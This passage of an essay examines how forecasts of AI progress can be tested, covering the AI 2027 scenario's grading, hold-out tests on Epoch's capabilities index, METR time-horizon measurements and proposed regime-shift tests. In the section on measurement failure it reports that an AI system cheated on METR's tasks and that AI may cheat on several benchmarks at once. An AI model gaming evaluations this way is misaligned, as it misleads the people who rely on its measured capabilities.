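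The successor, the AI Futures Model, drops the RE-Bench step and starts its simulation in 2012, so anyone can compare its results with what has happened since. Its developers now put more weight on accelerating horizons. The disputed assumption remains, although replication improved the arithmetic. According to the reply, such corrections are normal in a young field, and Davidson's model is another example.

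### Grading a scenario's pace

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) concludes that progress on quantitative measures ran at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, a score predicted to rise by 20 points in a year would rise by 13.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts progress at 58 to 66 per cent of the scenario's pace when predictions are grouped by category, its preferred method. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. In the scenario, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027. At 65 per cent of that pace, it would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, leaving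 aside any help from AI itself.

A forecast's grade can also change when someone re-measures its starting point. *AI 2027* included an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. METR then ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI tools. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that its early estimate had been too high, and that its estimate for late 2025 was now about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Suppose the scenario predicted that the speed-up would rise from 10 to 20 per cent, but it actually rose from 5 to 10. A grader using the published starting point would find no progress, while one using the corrected figure would find that the speed-up had doubled as predicted, although it rose by 5 percentage points instead of 10.

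A better grade would still provide little evidence about the model's structure, because the feedback from AI to AI research, on which the whole scenario depends, had barely begun in 2025. The next table compares two models with the same starting horizon of 15 minutes and the same first doubling time of 4.5 months.

| Time since the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
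|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 2 years | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 3 years | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 months | 256 hours | infinite |

After a year, the two models differ by about 20 per cent. That difference is too small to tell them apart, because METR's correction of March 2026 alone cut some recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. A forecaster could score 100 per cent for the first year with either model. A low score would not show that a model's structure is wrong, because a model with the right structure and a first doubling of seven months would also fall behind the scenario.

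Other forecasts have also been checked against events. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that asked people to predict that year's developments. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of his major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong. It also states what evidence would reverse each verdict, so its author has less freedom to reinterpret the predictions later.

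### A hold-out test on the Epoch Capabilities Index

In a hold-out test, a forecaster fits a model to one part of the data and scores it on another. Epoch AI's published scores provide an illustration. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score on its index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. The best score was 128.8 in May 2024 and 167 in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

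| Data used for the trend | Points a year | Forecast for September 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's trend before April 2024 | 8 | 147 | 20 too low |
| March 2023 to May 2024 only | 2.6 | 135 | 32 too low |
| May to December 2024 only | 23 | 183 | 16 too high |
| Epoch's trend after April 2024 | 15 | 163 | 4 too low |

The third forecast starts from 142.3 in December 2024, the score of OpenAI's o1, and the others start from May 2024.

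The earlier slope is uncertain. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, so the best score rose by only 3 points in the next 14 months. Much of Epoch's figure of 8 must therefore come from progress up to GPT-4. The old trend fails badly with either slope, but how badly depends on which years count as the old regime.

The apparent success in the last row isn't a hold-out result, because Epoch used data up to December 2025 to choose April 2024 as the date of the break and to estimate the slope of 15. A forecaster in the spring of 2024 had no reason to pick that month and could not have known the new slope. Someone who noticed the acceleration by the end of 2024 and extended it would have made the forecast in the third row, which is too high by almost as much as the old trend is too low. Robust forecasting devices run the same risk when they adjust to a few months of data.

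Only the scores from 2026 are new data for testing Epoch's second trend. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and adding 15 points a year gives 166 for September 2026, within a point of the actual result. The trend therefore predicted well for another year. The test can show that the trend changed in 2024 and that the new one has held since. It can't show why, because new training methods, higher spending and help from AI would all have raised the same score.

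### A change in progress or a failure of measurement

Before asking why a trend has broken, a forecaster needs to know that the measurement is still reliable. In June 2026, METR reported time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for the same system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimates differ depending on how METR scored runs in which the system cheated, for instance as failures or as successes.

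METR had put Claude Opus 4.6, from February, at about 12 hours. A doubling time of about four months would imply around 24 hours by June. The lowest figure for Sol suggests that progress had stopped, while the highest suggests more than four doublings in four months. These two figures differ by a factor of 24, or about 18 months of progress at the usual rate. If a modeller put any one of these numbers into the AI Futures Model, the choice of scoring rule would determine the conclusion.

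METR does not regard the June figures as robust, and warned in May that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its tracker showed no newer reading in early September. The two growth models in the table begin to differ widely only in the second year, when their horizons are 10 and 38 hours. METR's readings therefore become unreliable at about the point where they could begin to distinguish the two models.

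Several checks can distinguish a measurement failure from a real change in AI progress. If progress had stopped or accelerated sharply, other measures should have changed too, but the Epoch index rose by 17 points between August 2025 and September 2026, close to its usual rate. This comparison isn't fully independent, because AI may cheat on several benchmarks at once. METR could also apply each scoring rule to earlier systems. If results shift across the whole series, the rule matters more than the system. A forecaster can also check whether the new reading exceeds the longest tasks anyone has timed. If it does, it is an extrapolation under any scoring rule.

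Older benchmarks have failed in other ways. Sarma and colleagues describe MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects introduced in 2020. GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023. Later systems scored in the high 80s, too close together for small differences to be informative. A model of AI progress that used MMLU scores to measure capability would therefore have shown a slowdown after 2023 that was an artefact of the test. GPT-4 could also guess a missing answer option in 57 per cent of cases, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with fresh questions every month and private test sets under strict access controls. These measures make it harder to train for the test, but they don't help when the tasks are too short.

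### Tests aimed at a regime shift

Most tests so far concern a model's code or its pace. Economists who wanted to know whether an equation would still hold under a new policy looked for cases where something had already changed.

| Test | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Fit before a known break, then score after it | An inference from economics |
| Predict the effect of a policy before it happens | An inference from economics, close to the conditional forecasts in the RAND report |
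| Compare models with different structures | A proposal in the RAND report |
| Name in advance the observation that would retire a parameter | The Aschenbrenner scorecard does this for verdicts; its use for parameters is an inference |

**Fitting before a break.** A modeller can fit a model to data from before a break and test its forecasts on what came after, as Christ did when he tested his equations on 1948. For AI, the natural break is the spread of coding agents in 2025. A modeller could fit every parameter of the AI Futures Model to data up to the end of 2024 and then forecast software progress in 2026. The modeller should make the forecast twice, once with the chips and staff that people expected in 2024 and once with the actual figures. If only the first forecast fails, the expected inputs were wrong, as energy prices were for the Bank of England in 2021. If both fail, the equations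 or the measurements are at fault. The modeller should date the break by the release of the tools rather than by a change in the trend.

**Predicting a policy's effect.** When a government restricts chip exports or a laboratory announces a pause, modellers could publish the effect they expect before anyone sees the result. Sarma and colleagues want such conditional forecasts mainly because decision-makers need to know whether an action will change anything. The forecasts could also test a model, since one that has predicted trends well may still be wrong about a policy's effect.

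Ordinary policies may be too small to show which model is right. Suppose a laboratory loses half its research chips but keeps all its staff, and that research effort depends equally on both. If people can replace chips perfectly, effort falls to 75 per cent of its old level. It falls to 71 per cent with an elasticity of substitution of 1, to 67 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5, and to 50 per cent if people can't replace chips at all. The same four assumptions gave results from 1 to 50 times the old effort when AI multiplied labour by 100. A test based on the chip shortage would have little power to distinguish the first three, even though they imply very different futures after automation. The test would also have to account for whatever else the policy changed, such as how hard engineers looked for algorithms that need fewer chips.

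Comparing models is most informative where they disagree. GATE measures research effort by spending, while the AI Futures Model includes coding labour, experiments and research taste. If AI labour becomes very cheap, a laboratory may do far more research without spending more, and the two models should then give different forecasts of software progress. Their forecasts of next year's benchmark scores could easily be equally accurate. The epidemic models fitted the same deaths almost equally well with very different reproduction numbers.

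Tests of a risk model need to compare each part of its forecast with what happened. In the cyber models, 1,000 attempts with a 1.5 per cent chance of success and 1,500 attempts with a 1 per cent chance both give an average of 15 successful attacks. The first might mean that AI has made attackers more skilful, and the second that it has drawn in more of them, and defenders would respond differently to each. If a model forecast one and the other happened, scoring only the total damage would miss the error. It would be better to record forecasts of the number of attempts, the success rate at each step of an attack and the defenders' response before a new AI system is released. Many failed attempts are never recorded, though, so the number of attempts may be the hardest part to score.

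**Dropping a parameter.** A forecaster who believes that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last can say in advance what would change that belief. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, seven should take about 23 months with the 10 per cent reduction and about 31 without it. The forecaster could promise to drop the reduction if the seventh doubling has not happened after 28 months. But seven doublings from 15 minutes is 32 hours, which METR can't measure reliably at present. The forecaster therefore also has to specify the instrument, the rule for handling cheating, and what happens if the instrument becomes unreliable before the test is settled.

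Sarma and colleagues suggest something similar for planners. They write that the assumptions behind the longer timelines would need revision if AI systems come to do more than half of AI research. They are wary of automatic triggers because AI has passed many remarkable thresholds without any clear change in policy, and people disagree about what each one means. That caution makes sense for a government, which has to weigh more than one number. It is less justified for a modeller, who can otherwise keep an equation indefinitely by adding an adjustment after each miss, as forecasters did with add factors.

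### Few regimes and no final outcomes

All of these tests face the objection that AI has been through too few regimes to learn from. Sarma and colleagues point out that human-level AI would arrive only once, so no forecaster has a track record of predicting it. They cite an analysis of 95 older predictions, which found that experts and non-experts gave similar dates. Testing forecasts against milestones doesn't fully make up for this. If one new training method raises every benchmark score, twenty benchmark forecasts for the same year amount to little more than one test.

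The objection is right about the final date. A model could pass every test in this list and still get that date wrong by decades, because the change that matters most has not happened yet. Economists faced the same limit with super exogeneity, the assumption that a model's parameters stay the same when the process generating its inputs changes. They could refute it for past changes but only conjecture that it would hold for new ones.

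This objection is a much weaker reason not to test. The largest corrections to the AI 2027 model came from someone reading the code and running it backwards, which didn't require waiting for the final outcome or a new regime. Even one break can rule out a model if it fails badly afterwards, as the old trend in the capabilities index did.

AI researchers can also run experiments, which macroeconomists mostly can't. A laboratory could give some teams a hundred times more AI labour on the same chips and give other teams more chips. The four assumptions about substitution imply such different results that even a rough measurement would rule some of them out. METR's trial of agents on a small training task was a step in this direction. A result from small teams might not hold at full scale, because some algorithms help far more in large training runs than in small ones. Laboratories hold the best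 data on how AI affects research, such as productivity figures and records of code changes. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the laboratories could share these data with regulators or independent evaluators through a trusted consortium.
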